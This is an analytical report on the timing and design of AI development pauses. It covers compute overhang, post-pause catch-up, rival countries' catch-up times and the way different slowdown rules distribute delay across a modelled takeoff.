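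Nobody has measured ζ for AI development. It depends partly on whether one safety measure can cover several projects at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of testing wastewater for new diseases, which guards against every risky biology experiment under way, whereas safety equipment has to be installed in each laboratory. In an AI company, one automated monitor might watch many training runs, which would keep ζ low. If experts have to study each new model by hand, faster training leaves them less time per model and raises ζ.

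A late pause loses less of its delay to catch-up growth but makes the end of takeoff more abrupt. Without a pause, the developer covers the upper half of the capability scale in 2.9 months. This falls to 2.1 months after a year's pause at the start, and to 1.5 months after a pause at month 15. If danger rises steeply with speed, an uncontrolled restart is especially risky late in takeoff, because the developer goes from a standstill to crossing the most dangerous levels at nearly twice the usual speed.

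### The overhang argument

Critics of pausing often argue that a pause could make the eventual takeoff explosive. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire. Hardware and algorithms would improve while AI development stood still, and AI would then leap forward when the pause ended, which he considers riskier than steady progress. Society would also have had no chance to learn from living with weaker systems. In his extreme case, the pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on consumer hardware, where no government can control them.

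The AI Futures Project, which favours pacing, shares part of this worry. It warns that a lot of unused compute could build up during a long international agreement and lead to a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed, and it has proposed a way to destroy such compute. It is less concerned about domestic pacing, which would be much shorter. Another proposal for pacing, *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, leaves open whether stockpiled compute would create an overhang and whether that would be dangerous.

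AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a cap on training compute leads to a sudden jump in progress only if the cap ends abruptly or companies find a way around it, and only if they can then catch up with where they would have been. A permanent cap creates no jump, and a government that raises its cap gradually can control how fast progress resumes. Some other ways of slowing AI, such as making compute more expensive, don't leave a stock of unused compute behind.

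The second condition can hold to different degrees. At one extreme, a company returns at once to the path it would have followed without the pause, so the pause causes no delay in the end. At the other, it resumes from where it stopped at its old rate, so a year's pause delays everything by a year. AI Impacts expects the result to fall between these extremes, and Gan's figure of a 5.2-month delay for a pause at the start also falls between them.

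AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt full catch-up. A very large training run goes better if the company completed one a tenth of the size a year earlier. New models also bring in revenue, attract investors and staff, and help with research, and a company that has paused has had fewer of these benefits. Catch-up could therefore be smaller than Gan's figure, because he assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever the developer does. But he also leaves out ideas that accumulate during the pause, which would make catch-up larger.

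### A model of how a pause could backfire

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a forum post, gives another reason to expect a faster takeoff. In the post's model, capability is the sum of three inputs, each measured on a logarithmic scale: the money spent on training, the computing power each dollar buys, and the efficiency of the software. Each input can improve only so far. Takeoff starts at a fixed level of capability, such as when AI can do 90 percent of cognitive work.

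Because the threshold is fixed, less progress on one input before takeoff means more on the others. If a pause holds back software while spending and hardware keep growing, AI eventually reaches the threshold with less efficient software and more computing power. This leaves more software improvements to be made during takeoff, and AI researchers can make these fastest because they don't have to wait for new factories or data centres. The extra computing power speeds up takeoff further, because a company that needed a larger computer to train its model can then use it to run more copies of the model as AI researchers.

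The post's main example is faster investment. If companies use up the room for more spending three times as fast before takeoff, the maximum speed of takeoff rises from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude of compute-equivalent progress a year. Without the effect of extra AI researchers, it rises only from 25.5 to 28. The author warns that the relative change matters more than these absolute numbers. The author did not simulate a pause in software research, but infers that it would have a similar effect. If companies would have reached the limit on spending before takeoff anyway, investing earlier does not change the maximum speed.

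The mechanism is plausible, but the post is weak evidence of how large the effect is. The author chose some parameters arbitrarily and spent 33 hours on it. A commenter objected that the model assumes constant room for more spending, although the world's growing supply of AI chips increases that room every year. The post also measures only the maximum speed and leaves out any safety research done during the extra time. Even if the speed doubled, we could infer little about total risk without an estimate of how danger depends on speed.

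The argument also applies to only some pauses. A halt that starts when the Automated Coder arrives can't change how much software progress came before it, but a halt that starts years earlier could. The earlier halt would matter most if it stopped software research but let chip production continue.

### Six months now for three months later

A rough rule from the forum debate assumes that hardware and algorithms contribute about equally to progress. An early six-month halt to algorithmic work would then leave half of the usual progress going, and AI would quickly advance by about three months' worth when the halt ended. People would gain six months with today's AI but lose about three with the stronger AI that follows.

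Gan's assumptions give a similar answer if they also hold before takeoff. Suppose a developer halts capability research for the last six months before it would have reached the Automated Coder. The Automated Coder then arrives 4.4 months late by the catch-up formula, and takeoff lasts 15.3 months instead of 18, a loss of 2.7 months.

Under the six-for-three rule, each month gained early loses half a month later, so this trade is worthwhile only if an early month is worth at least half as much as a later one. In the earlier illustration, an early month was worth only an eighth as much, and with the more optimistic guesses just over a third, so the trade would be bad either way.

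The comparison is somewhat unfair to early pauses because it values the lost months as if they were a pause at the Automated Coder. Some of those months come near the end of takeoff, where spending less time with each model also avoids a lot of state hazard. Still, the exchange rate shows why an early pause needs a plan for the compute that builds up.

### Making developers repeat the original pace

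A government could prevent catch-up by limiting the share of compute that developers use for capability research after the pause. In Gan's scenario, compute quadruples in a year, so after a twelve-month pause, an eighth of a developer's compute is as much as half was before. A developer limited to an eighth for the rest of takeoff would reach every later capability level exactly twelve months late.

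The remaining compute could serve customers or go to safety research. Under the most cautious plan, the developer puts all its compute into safety research for a year, then moves an eighth to capability research and keeps the rest on safety until takeoff ends. Gan calculates a 2 percent risk of catastrophe for this plan at the fitted safety yield. But customers would get nothing for 30 months, which no company is likely to accept willingly.

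Repeating the original pace after a pause is safer than catching up only if safety research is reasonably productive. In Gan's equations, for a pause at the start with an ordinary safety share, the two rules are equally risky when the yield of safety research is about 30 percent of its fitted value. Below that, catching up is safer because the extra months mostly add exposure to dangerous models. If danger rises more than proportionally with speed, repeating the original pace becomes preferable at lower yields too, because the developer never goes faster than it would have without the pause.

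Such a rule is also harder to keep in place than a simple pause, since someone has to enforce it for another 18 months. A cap on compute isn't enough if researchers have found better algorithms, because the same compute would then produce faster progress. The government would have to lower the cap as algorithms improved, or tie it to measured capability.

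## Evidence on the size of post-pause catch-up

Gan's estimate that an early pause produces a 5.2-month delay depends on compute doubling every six months, even during the pause. Recent chip data suggest somewhat slower growth, and a long pause could reduce chip orders. How many ideas would build up during the pause depends on whether researchers can find them without very large experiments.

### How fast compute grows

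The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to an October 2026 estimate in *AI chips*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI. In 2023, this computing power grew about sixfold as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 chip after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

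Chip companies don't consistently publish exact sales, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database relies on company statements, analysts' estimates and media reports. It converts each chip into "H100-equivalents" by comparing its operations per second with an H100's. For most estimates, the top of the 90 percent interval is about twice the bottom. This leaves large uncertainty about the number of chips, but growth rates are more reliable if the estimates are too high or too low by a similar proportion each year.

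Other measures have grown faster. Total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months, by an earlier Epoch AI estimate. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every five months, according to Epoch AI. Training compute can outgrow the chip supply only if each run uses a larger share of the world's chips or lasts longer, and neither can go on forever.

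The right input to Gan's model is the growth rate of a single developer's compute, which could still exceed that of the world's total compute. At the end of 2025, companies dedicated to frontier AI, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, used only a small part of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were in operation. One developer could therefore keep doubling its compute every six months by taking chips from other users. For the industry as a whole, a doubling time of nine months is a better guess.

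Counting operations may also understate how much faster research could go after a pause. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The two differ because running agents also depends on memory and on communication between chips. If AI agents do much of the research, the number a developer can run could grow far more during a year's pause than its computing capacity does.

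### Whether chips would keep arriving

A one-year pause would probably leave a large overhang even if it stopped chip sales from growing. When sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year, another year of sales at the current rate would increase the world's stock of compute by about 92 percent, compared with 150 percent if sales kept growing. Chip deliveries would have to fall sharply to prevent an overhang.

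A long pause is more likely than a short one to slow chip development and drive away investors and researchers. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a 2023 survey, points out that AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips and the only one for Google's TPUs. If developers can't train better models for several years, they have less reason to buy chips, and chipmakers have less reason to improve them. Investors may also doubt that the pause will end on time and put their money elsewhere. Researchers would be slower than investors both to leave the field and to return.

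Companies are vulnerable to such a loss of confidence because of how they pay for chips. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, as of June 2026 their combined capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Any spending above that cash flow has to come from reserves or outside finance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AI labs also depend mostly on outside investment rather than revenue.

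But customers could keep using existing models during a pause in capability research, and companies would still need chips to run them. A pause with a credible end date might hardly affect chip orders, since every developer would want to be ready when it ended. A reader of the AI Impacts survey also objected that compute will keep getting cheaper whether or not frontier AI pauses. Gan's assumption of uninterrupted growth is therefore reasonable, if somewhat high, for a one-year pause, but much harder to defend for one lasting several years.

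### Where algorithmic progress comes from

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Cunningham and colleagues list three estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency. One is threefold and covers pretraining, the main stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of data. The other two are 3.5-fold and tenfold and cover the whole training process.

If these estimates are right, ideas contribute at least as much to progress as chips do. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency triples, compute supplies about 45 percent of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency grows tenfold instead, compute's share falls to 28 percent. A pause that stopped new ideas but not chip deliveries would then prevent most of a normal year's progress from building up during the pause.

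However, these estimates may overstate how much progress came from ideas. Researchers usually attribute to algorithms any improvement that compute growth does not explain, but some algorithms work better with more compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of a 22,000-fold efficiency gain that earlier work had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed improvements from small language models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

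The biggest gains came from changes that matter more at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, they attribute 88 percent of the gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and training data. This is a long extrapolation, because their largest model had only 29 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns).

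If they are right, a developer that restarts with more compute will get some "algorithmic" progress without any new ideas, because its existing methods will work better at the larger scale. New ideas without more compute would help much less. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability equals compute times algorithmic quality, but quality counts only up to the amount of compute. If compute and quality both start at 1, quadrupling quality alone adds nothing, quadrupling compute alone makes capability four times as high, and quadrupling both makes it 16 times as high.

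The same authors offer another reading of the evidence. Developers may have concentrated on algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If a pause or cap held compute down for years, researchers might look for methods that work well with less of it, and past algorithmic progress would then be a poor guide to what they could achieve.

### How much compute it takes to find an idea

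An idea that pays off only in large models may still take little compute to discover. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute behind 36 pretraining innovations used in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or under a cap of eight H100 chips. Among the innovations that used significant resources, compute requirements doubled every year, which is slower than the recent growth in chip sales.

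Barnett's result is compatible with that of Gundlach and colleagues, since Barnett's concerns how much compute it takes to find ideas and theirs concerns the scale at which those ideas become useful. But Barnett's "half" is a count of innovations, and the half that needed more compute could include the most valuable ones.

How many ideas accumulate therefore depends on what the pause forbids. If it bans only large training runs, researchers can keep finding ideas in small experiments and try them at scale once the ban ends. If one developer halts all its capability research, it stops producing ideas but can still read what universities and rivals publish. Only a halt that covers small experiments everywhere would come close to Gan's assumption that no ideas accumulate, and such a halt would be far harder to enforce.

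A developer might also try to make up for missing experiments with more research labour, human or AI. If labour can replace compute, researchers could work out designs during the pause and use them as soon as it ended. If it can't, they would finish the pause with many untested ideas and need time and chips to find out which ones work.

Developers use a lot of compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and the rest to final training runs. That split reflects what OpenAI chose to do when compute was available, so it doesn't show how much the company could have done without it. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour replaces compute, using changes in their relative prices, but the results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly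 chosen amounts of labour and compute. An easier option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

AI labour doesn't remove the need for chips either. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. AI labour and research experiments increasingly compete for the same hardware.

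Spending patterns give a rough check on Gan's assumption that research speed grows with the square root of compute. If a company divides its budget efficiently, an input's share of spending shows how strongly research effort responds to it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing models, so compute's share could be as high as two thirds. Doubling compute would then raise research effort by up to 59 percent, compared with 41 percent under Gan's assumption. Catch-up would be correspondingly faster if progress speeds up in proportion to effort.

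### What happened after other technologies were held back

The AI Impacts survey looked for overhang in several hundred graphs of technological progress, taken from a database with 135 entries and a set of 21 case studies. Overhang would appear as a steady trend, a halt with an outside cause such as war or regulation, and then rapid growth back to the trend, driven by inputs that had improved during the halt. The survey found one partial case of this pattern.

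Progress on the land speed record stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and did not properly resume until 1963. By then, private buyers could get jet engines developed for aircraft. The first jet-powered record began two years of very rapid progress, but the record did not quite return to its old trend before stalling again.

Land speed records are only a loose parallel for AI. Very fast cars make up almost none of the market for jet engines, so the engines kept improving whether or not anyone was trying to break the record, whereas AI developers are among the chip industry's most important customers. There was also little money in land speed records, so nobody was in a hurry to put a jet engine in a car, but AI companies would have a strong financial incentive to use new chips immediately.

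The other cases fit less well:

| Technology | What happened | Why it is a poor example of overhang |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cables | Progress stalled, then returned to its trend | The next design needed three changes at once, so the delay was technical |
| Particle accelerators | Slow periods alternated with fast ones | Old designs reached their limits and new ones replaced them |
| Alcohol in the United States | Prohibition ended in 1933 after 13 years | Consumption was lower afterwards, and data on production costs are missing |
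| Recombinant DNA | Scientists halted experiments in 1974 | Strict guidelines replaced the halt, and rules are still tighter than before it |

Nuclear power only provides evidence about how much catch-up people expect. Its construction costs were falling in the 1960s, then rose steeply as safety rules tightened. Advocates of looser rules hope to return to 1960s costs, about a tenth of today's, but they don't expect costs to fall to where the old trend would have taken them by now.

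AI Impacts concludes that progress after a pause would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate than leap forward. The survey is good evidence against assuming full catch-up, but weaker evidence about the partial catch-up that Gan calculates, because graphs that span decades would barely show a developer recovering half of a one-year halt. The survey also doesn't count how many of its technologies had an outside halt while their inputs kept improving, so we can't use it to estimate how often overhang fails to appear when the conditions for it exist. One of its main explanations, that temporary bans tend to become permanent or give way to stricter rules, applies less to a developer that voluntarily stops for a year.

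### How the recovered share changes with compute growth

The next table applies Gan's catch-up formula to a twelve-month pause. It varies only the growth rate of compute, keeping the full-speed takeoff at 18 months and the square-root relationship between compute and research speed. The recovered share is the fraction of the twelve months that the developer has made up by the end of takeoff.

| Compute doubles every | Delay to end of takeoff, pause at month 0 | Share recovered, pause at month 0 | Share recovered, pause at month 12 |
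|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.2 months | 56% | 23% |
| 9 months | 6.7 months | 44% | 17% |
| 12 months | 7.6 months | 36% | 14% |
| 24 months | 9.4 months | 21% | 8% |

With the nine-month doubling time seen in recent chip sales, an immediate one-year pause delays the end of takeoff by six weeks more than in Gan's scenario, but catch-up still offsets more than two fifths of the pause.

The other uncertainties can matter just as much. If sales had been doubling every nine months, stayed flat during the pause and then resumed growing, and the developer's compute followed the world's stock, the developer would recover about 21 percent of the year instead of 44 percent. If sales grew throughout and research speed responded to compute as strongly as the spending figures allow, the share would be about 53 percent. None of these figures includes ideas that others publish during the pause, which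 would raise the recovered share by an amount that nobody has measured.

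## How the lead over rivals limits when delay can be taken

A front-runner that slows down alone gains time only until its closest rival catches up. After that, the rival can build the stronger system itself, perhaps with less care. The lead therefore limits how long one company or country can delay by itself, and any lead it uses early may not be available later.

### The case for saving the lead

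*Slowing AI* argues that leading developers should save their lead for the end, because a lead they use up now won't be available later. Saving it lets them slow down when time is most valuable, and they can coordinate more easily if few others have caught up.

Early restraint uses up the lead only when it slows the front-runner more than its rivals. A temporary ban on training runs above 10^25 operations would do this, because it would hold back only the developers large enough to attempt such runs while the others caught up. More expensive compute would slow everyone by about the same amount, and slower sharing of ideas would mainly slow those behind. Saving the lead for later is therefore a reason to avoid early measures that mostly restrain the front-runner, but not the other kinds.

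*Planning for Extreme AI Risks* advises an imagined safety-minded company to scale up aggressively until AI makes software research more than about three times as fast. Until then, the company should spend most of its safety resources on preparation, including very strong security. It should consider options such as a long coordinated pause only after that point.

One objection to saving the lead is that the company may never use it. At every point, its leaders must choose between a certain loss of profits, and perhaps of their position, if they pause and a possible catastrophe if they continue. Advocates of an immediate pause doubt that anyone under that much pressure will judge the danger fairly. Governments are unreliable too. The AI Futures Project warns that a government that plans to wait for the Automated Coder may change its mind before then.

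Gan's model of three competing companies shows how strong competitive pressure would have to be to make them race at full speed. At that speed, a month of delay would remove 0.083 of cumulative hazard. A company that bore a third of the hazard and discounted the future at 0.25 percent a month would accept the delay if it removed just 0.0075. The companies race anyway because each fears losing the market to the others. Gan chose the strength of this fear to produce that result, so the model does not measure how strong the fear actually is.

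Saving the lead for later can still be better than using it early. In the earlier illustration, a month of delay was worth 0.015 well before takeoff and 0.117 at the Automated Coder. If each month of delay used early leaves one less for later, saving a month is better as long as the chance of using it later is above 13 percent. With the more optimistic guesses about early research, the chance has to be above 38 percent. But the saved delay should be used in the early part of takeoff, since in Gan's scenario a pause in the last two months adds more hazard than it removes.

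### How long a rival would need to catch up

The AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead is four to eight months. However, it thinks China would need about a year to catch up after an American halt, because China would have fewer new American algorithms to use and no newer American models for distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds a model of the rival from these estimates. The rival does its own research and also copies from the front-runner, closing a fixed share of the remaining capability gap each month:

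rival's monthly progress = own research + 0.106 × capability gap.

If the front-runner stops, its rival has less to copy as the gap shrinks. By Gan's equations, a rival that starts six months behind closes about three fifths of the gap in the first six months but needs another six to close the rest, even though its own research more than doubles in speed over the year.

Gan works backwards from the two estimates to find how much the rival copies. If u is the ratio of copied progress to the rival's own when the front-runner stops, and the rival was keeping pace until then, a version with constant research speed gives

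catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u.

A six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time give a ratio of 2, which requires u to be about 3.9. Copying then supplies 80 percent of the rival's progress if research speed is constant, or 81 percent in the full model, where research accelerates. At constant speed, a four-month lead would raise the share to 94 percent, and an eight-month lead would lower it to 58 percent. The 81 percent is therefore derived from judgments about the lead and the catch-up time, not from measurements of how much China copies, and a small change in either judgment changes it substantially.

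A rival that does more of its own research catches up sooner, because that research doesn't slow as the gap closes. The table shows Gan's results for a rival six months behind. The middle column converts the rival's research speed into compute using Gan's square-root rule.

| Share of rival's progress that is copied | Compute that would match its own research, as a share of the front-runner's | Rival's catch-up time |
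|---|---|---|
| 81% | 2% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 8% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 18% | 7.6 months |
| None | 50% | 6.0 months |
| None | 100% | 4.4 months |

A rival with the same compute as the front-runner needs less than six months to make up a six-month gap, because it repeats the front-runner's earlier work with more chips than the front-runner had at the time.

The rival therefore takes a year to catch up only if its own research is very weak. If China's own research were worth a tenth of the front-runner's compute instead of a fiftieth, it would catch up in eight to nine months. An American government that planned a twelve-month pause would then lose its lead with about a third of the pause left.

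### Whether a spent lead grows back

*Slowing AI* treats a lead as something a developer can use only once. In Gan's model, that is true of some rivals but not others.

A rival that depends on copying can't keep up once it has drawn level, because there is nothing left to copy. When the front-runner resumes its old speed, it pulls ahead again until the gap is wide enough for copying to keep the rival moving at the same pace. If the pause used up the whole lead, Gan's constant-speed equation gives the share of the old gap that has returned after t months as

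1 − e^(−0.106t).

Half of the gap returns in about six and a half months, and 72 percent in a year. But a rival that was keeping pace entirely through its own research would stay level, and the lead would be permanently lost.

If the rival mostly copies, this weakens the case against early delay. In the earlier illustration, a month of delay before takeoff was worthwhile if it reduced the later delay available by less than about four days. If the lead grows back at this rate, using a month of it at least 19 months before the Automated Coder would meet that condition. But Gan fitted the rate to a scenario that begins at the Automated Coder, so applying it to earlier years is a guess. The equation also leaves out customers, staff and investors that a front-runner might permanently lose when a rival catches up.

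A lead saved for later also changes over time. In Gan's full-speed race, the rival's catch-up time starts at 12 months and never falls below 9.9, so a front-runner that waits loses at most about two months of possible delay. This assumes nobody steals the front-runner's models.

### How slowly a front-runner can go

A front-runner can slow down and stay ahead as long as it still moves at least as fast as the rival's own research. In Gan's scenario, the rival's own research is 13 percent as fast as the front-runner's at full speed, at the same capability and date. Because speed grows with the square root of compute, the front-runner can match that pace with about 0.9 percent of its compute, instead of the usual 50 percent.

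Staying barely ahead is still dangerous. With a research share of 0.85 percent, the front-runner takes 47 months to finish takeoff, and the rival catches up just as it finishes. The risk of catastrophe across both countries is then 72 percent, of which 59 percentage points come from the rival. Gan finds that the best constant share is 2.5 percent if safety gets its usual 5 percent of compute, with a global risk of 57 percent. Without a foreign rival, developers acting together would choose a share of 0.06 percent and face a risk of 6 percent. The rival's presence therefore rules out most of the otherwise worthwhile slowdown.

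The AI Futures Project points out that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. But a government that waits until China has nearly caught up would have to rush its restart just when its companies were about to train more dangerous models.

### Why a late slowdown can raise global risk

Gan tests two rules that mostly slow the later stages of takeoff. One caps the front-runner's monthly hazard, and the other lets it use only older models for AI research. Without a rival, the cap would lower the front-runner's risk from 75 to 65 percent, and the older-model rule would lower it to 68 percent. The next table adds a rival that keeps going at full speed.

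| Front-runner's policy | Global risk | From front-runner | From rival | Global risk if both countries must finish takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Cap on monthly hazard | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Only older models for research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| 12-month pause at the start, with research compute moved to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| Slowdown with 5% of compute for research and 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |

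Both late slowdowns make the front-runner less likely to cause a catastrophe but raise the total risk of one. The front-runner slows down when its models are already very capable, which gives the rival time to reach the same dangerous levels of capability. Gan also assumes that the rival's safety research is half as productive, so the rival's models are more dangerous at any given level.

During a pause at the start, the rival is still working toward the Automated Coder, and Gan counts no hazard from the rival until it reaches that point. The front-runner's researchers therefore gain a year of safety knowledge while the rival is fairly harmless. When the pause ends, the front-runner restarts with the compute it has built up and moves ahead again.

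The increase in global risk depends on an assumption about when the danger ends. In the first four columns, the danger in both countries ends when either one reaches top-expert-dominating AI, perhaps because the winner intervenes to make the other's systems safe, so a delay by the front-runner prolongs the rival's danger. In the last column, the rival's danger continues until it finishes takeoff too. The late slowdowns then no longer raise global risk, but a year's pause hardly lowers it, because the rival goes through all of takeoff with its weaker safety research.

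In that case, what the rival knows about safety matters more than the front-runner's speed. If the rival's safety research were as productive as the front-runner's usual programme, global risk after the year's pause would be 62 percent instead of 94 percent. If the rival kept its weaker programme but adopted half of the front-runner's safety progress, the risk would be 47 percent. A front-runner that pauses alone therefore has a strong reason to publish its safety results, provided they don't also help the rival build stronger models.

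The best time to use the lead depends on how long takeoff lasts. In the 18-month scenario, global risk is lowest if the front-runner pauses immediately. If takeoff lasts 36 months, the best time to start the pause is month 14.8, when the front-runner has covered only about 8 percent of the capability range, and the remaining risk is 49 percent. Even at this later start, models are still not close to matching top experts.

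### When slowing early protects the lead

A front-runner can also lose its lead to theft. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to protect their models from a determined state. If they race to superhuman AI before they fix their security, China could steal the same systems almost immediately. Slowing capability research while working as fast as possible on security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most.

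Suppose a front-runner's closest rival would need 12 months to catch up, but there is a 50 percent chance that the front-runner loses its whole lead to theft during takeoff. Its expected lead is six months. If slowing down early uses up three months of the lead but gives the company time to cut the chance of theft to 20 percent, the expected lead rises to 0.8 × 9, or 7.2 months. The early slowdown increases the expected lead as long as it brings the chance of theft below one in three.

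This works only if security is limited more by time than by money or effort. If a company could secure its models just as well while going at full speed, it would do better to keep the three months of lead. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* recommends combining rapid scaling with security work for a similar reason.

Better protection also helps against gradual copying. In Gan's scenario, halving the rate at which the rival copies lengthens its catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. The front-runner can then pause for 15.2 months, and global risk falls from 29 to 18 percent. Cutting the speed of the rival's own research by a quarter, for example through limits on chip sales, lengthens the catch-up time to 13.5 months and lowers the risk to 24 percent. (Gan doesn't estimate the cost of either measure or whether it is feasible.)

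These results probably understate the value of security. Gan assumes that copying steadily closes about a tenth of the gap each month, but a rival that steals a finished model closes nearly all of it in a day. A theft late in takeoff would also give the rival a very dangerous model without the safety knowledge needed to handle it.

### What a month of lead is worth

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) recommends Plan A, a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to a summary by the website Timewell, the alternatives include using some of the American lead for safety (Plan C) and racing at full speed (Plan D).

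In the group's worked example of a similar choice, the risk is 75 percent at full speed and 40 percent under the safety-case regime. If the regime uses the whole year of available delay and all of the improvement comes from time, each month of delay lowers the risk by an average of 2.9 percentage points. That is probably too high for time alone, because the regime would also push companies to use safer designs and withdraw models that misbehave.

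The next table compares this with values worked out from Gan's model. All of them are averages over the stated period.

| Use of the lead | Risk before | Risk after | Months of delay | Cumulative hazard removed per month | Fall in risk per month (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's example | 75% | 40% | 12 | 0.07 | 2.9 |
| Short pause, no danger from a rival | 75% | 46% | 4.4 | 0.17 | 6.6 |
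| Year's pause with a racing rival | 80% | 29% | 12 | 0.11 | 4.3 |
| Extending that pause after halving the rate of copying | 25% | 18% | 3.2 | 0.03 | 2.2 |

The rows aren't independent evidence, because Gan fitted the productivity of safety research to the AI Futures Project's 40 percent. Gan's pauses remove more hazard per month mainly because the front-runner moves its idle research compute into safety. The short pause also looks somewhat better than it should, because that calculation leaves out the front-runner's own catching up after the pause.

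The value of the lead depends heavily on how the front-runner uses its compute. If it spends the year serving customers and does no dedicated safety research, global risk falls only from 80 to 71 percent, less than one percentage point a month, and the rival overtakes it.

The second row matters most for a country that is unsure of its lead. If its rival has equal compute, the country can pause for at most 4.4 months, which lowers the risk by 29 percentage points, compared with 60 points for a full year on the same assumptions. Each month of a pause reduces the risk by less than the month before. If the rival turns out to be stronger than expected and the country has to cut its pause short, it therefore loses the least valuable months first, provided it notices in time to restart.

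## Which slowdown rules delay early stages and which delay late ones

If a country can accept about a year of delay, the rule it uses to slow developers largely determines how strong models are during that year. Some rules add most of the delay while models are still close to the Automated Coder, while others add almost none until models are much stronger.

### Four rules and where they add time

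The AI Futures Project proposes four rules for American developers. It would bring them in roughly in this order, choosing only one of the middle two:

- **Pause.** Companies must use all their compute to serve customers, which leaves none for training. This is a stopgap until other rules are ready.
- **Fixed compute shares.** At least 70 percent of compute goes to customers and 25 percent to safety research that the company publishes. Capability research gets the remaining 5 percent.
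- **Older-model rule.** AI may help with AI research only if it finished training at least nine months ago.
- **Risk cap.** The government caps each company's assessed risk, for example at 1 percent a month, as in the safety-case regime of the running example.

The table below applies these rules to Gan's 18-month takeoff. It divides the capability scale into quarters, and advancing through each quarter makes a model about 1.8 times as fast at research with the same compute. All the figures follow from Gan's equations and assumed inputs. Except in the nine-month row, each rule is just strict enough to make the most delayed capability level arrive a year late.

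| Rule | Months added in first quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Last quarter | Delay to end of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month pause at the start | 7.4 | −1.3 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 5.2 |
| Fixed shares (7.7% for capability research) | 9.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 12.0 |
| Models at least 9 months old | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 7.6 |
| Models at least 21 months old | 4.5 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 12.0 |
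| Risk cap (hazard of 0.049 a month) | 0 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 12.0 |
| *Time taken at full speed* | *11.0* | *4.1* | *1.9* | *1.0* | – |

A pause adds all its time at one level of capability, and post-pause catch-up then takes some of it back at every later level.

Four fifths of the delay from fixed shares comes in the first quarter of the scale. One reason is that a full-speed developer already spends 11 of its 18 months there, so slowing down adds more months there than later. The other is that a year's growth in compute doubles research speed, so a developer that reaches the final levels a year late is only about a fifth slower there than a full-speed developer.

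Gan's 7.7 percent for capability research is close to what the AI Futures Project envisions. The group expects published safety research to help capability research about as much as another 5 percent of compute would, bringing the total to the equivalent of 10 percent. By Gan's formula, that total would delay the end of takeoff by about 10 months. Without the help from safety research, the delay would be 15 months, longer than the rival's estimated catch-up time.

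The older-model rule adds time more evenly. The faster models improve, the further a nine-month-old model falls behind the newest one, so the rule more than doubles the length of the last quarter. The AI Futures Project finds the same pattern in its own simulations, where the rule allows faster progress than fixed shares at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. It thinks people who doubt that takeoff will be fast might accept the rule, since it would have little effect if they are right.

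The risk cap has no effect until month 13.1, when the full-speed hazard reaches the limit. More than ten of the twelve months of delay it adds fall in the upper half of the scale.

The AI Futures Project preferred the risk cap in August 2026, at least if a government could run it well, because the group wants extra time late and fixed shares add it early. A risk cap also rewards precautions other than slowing down. The group did see one advantage in spending more time with weaker models, because rivals then have less to steal or copy.

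Compute shares could also add time later if they were adjustable. The AI Futures Project suggests adjusting the minimums as auditors measure new models' capabilities, and a government could raise them as models approach dangerous levels. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends adjustable caps or taxes over a complete pause for a similar reason. Nobody can tell exactly when the critical period will begin, and a developer that stops too soon also stops gathering evidence about when it will.

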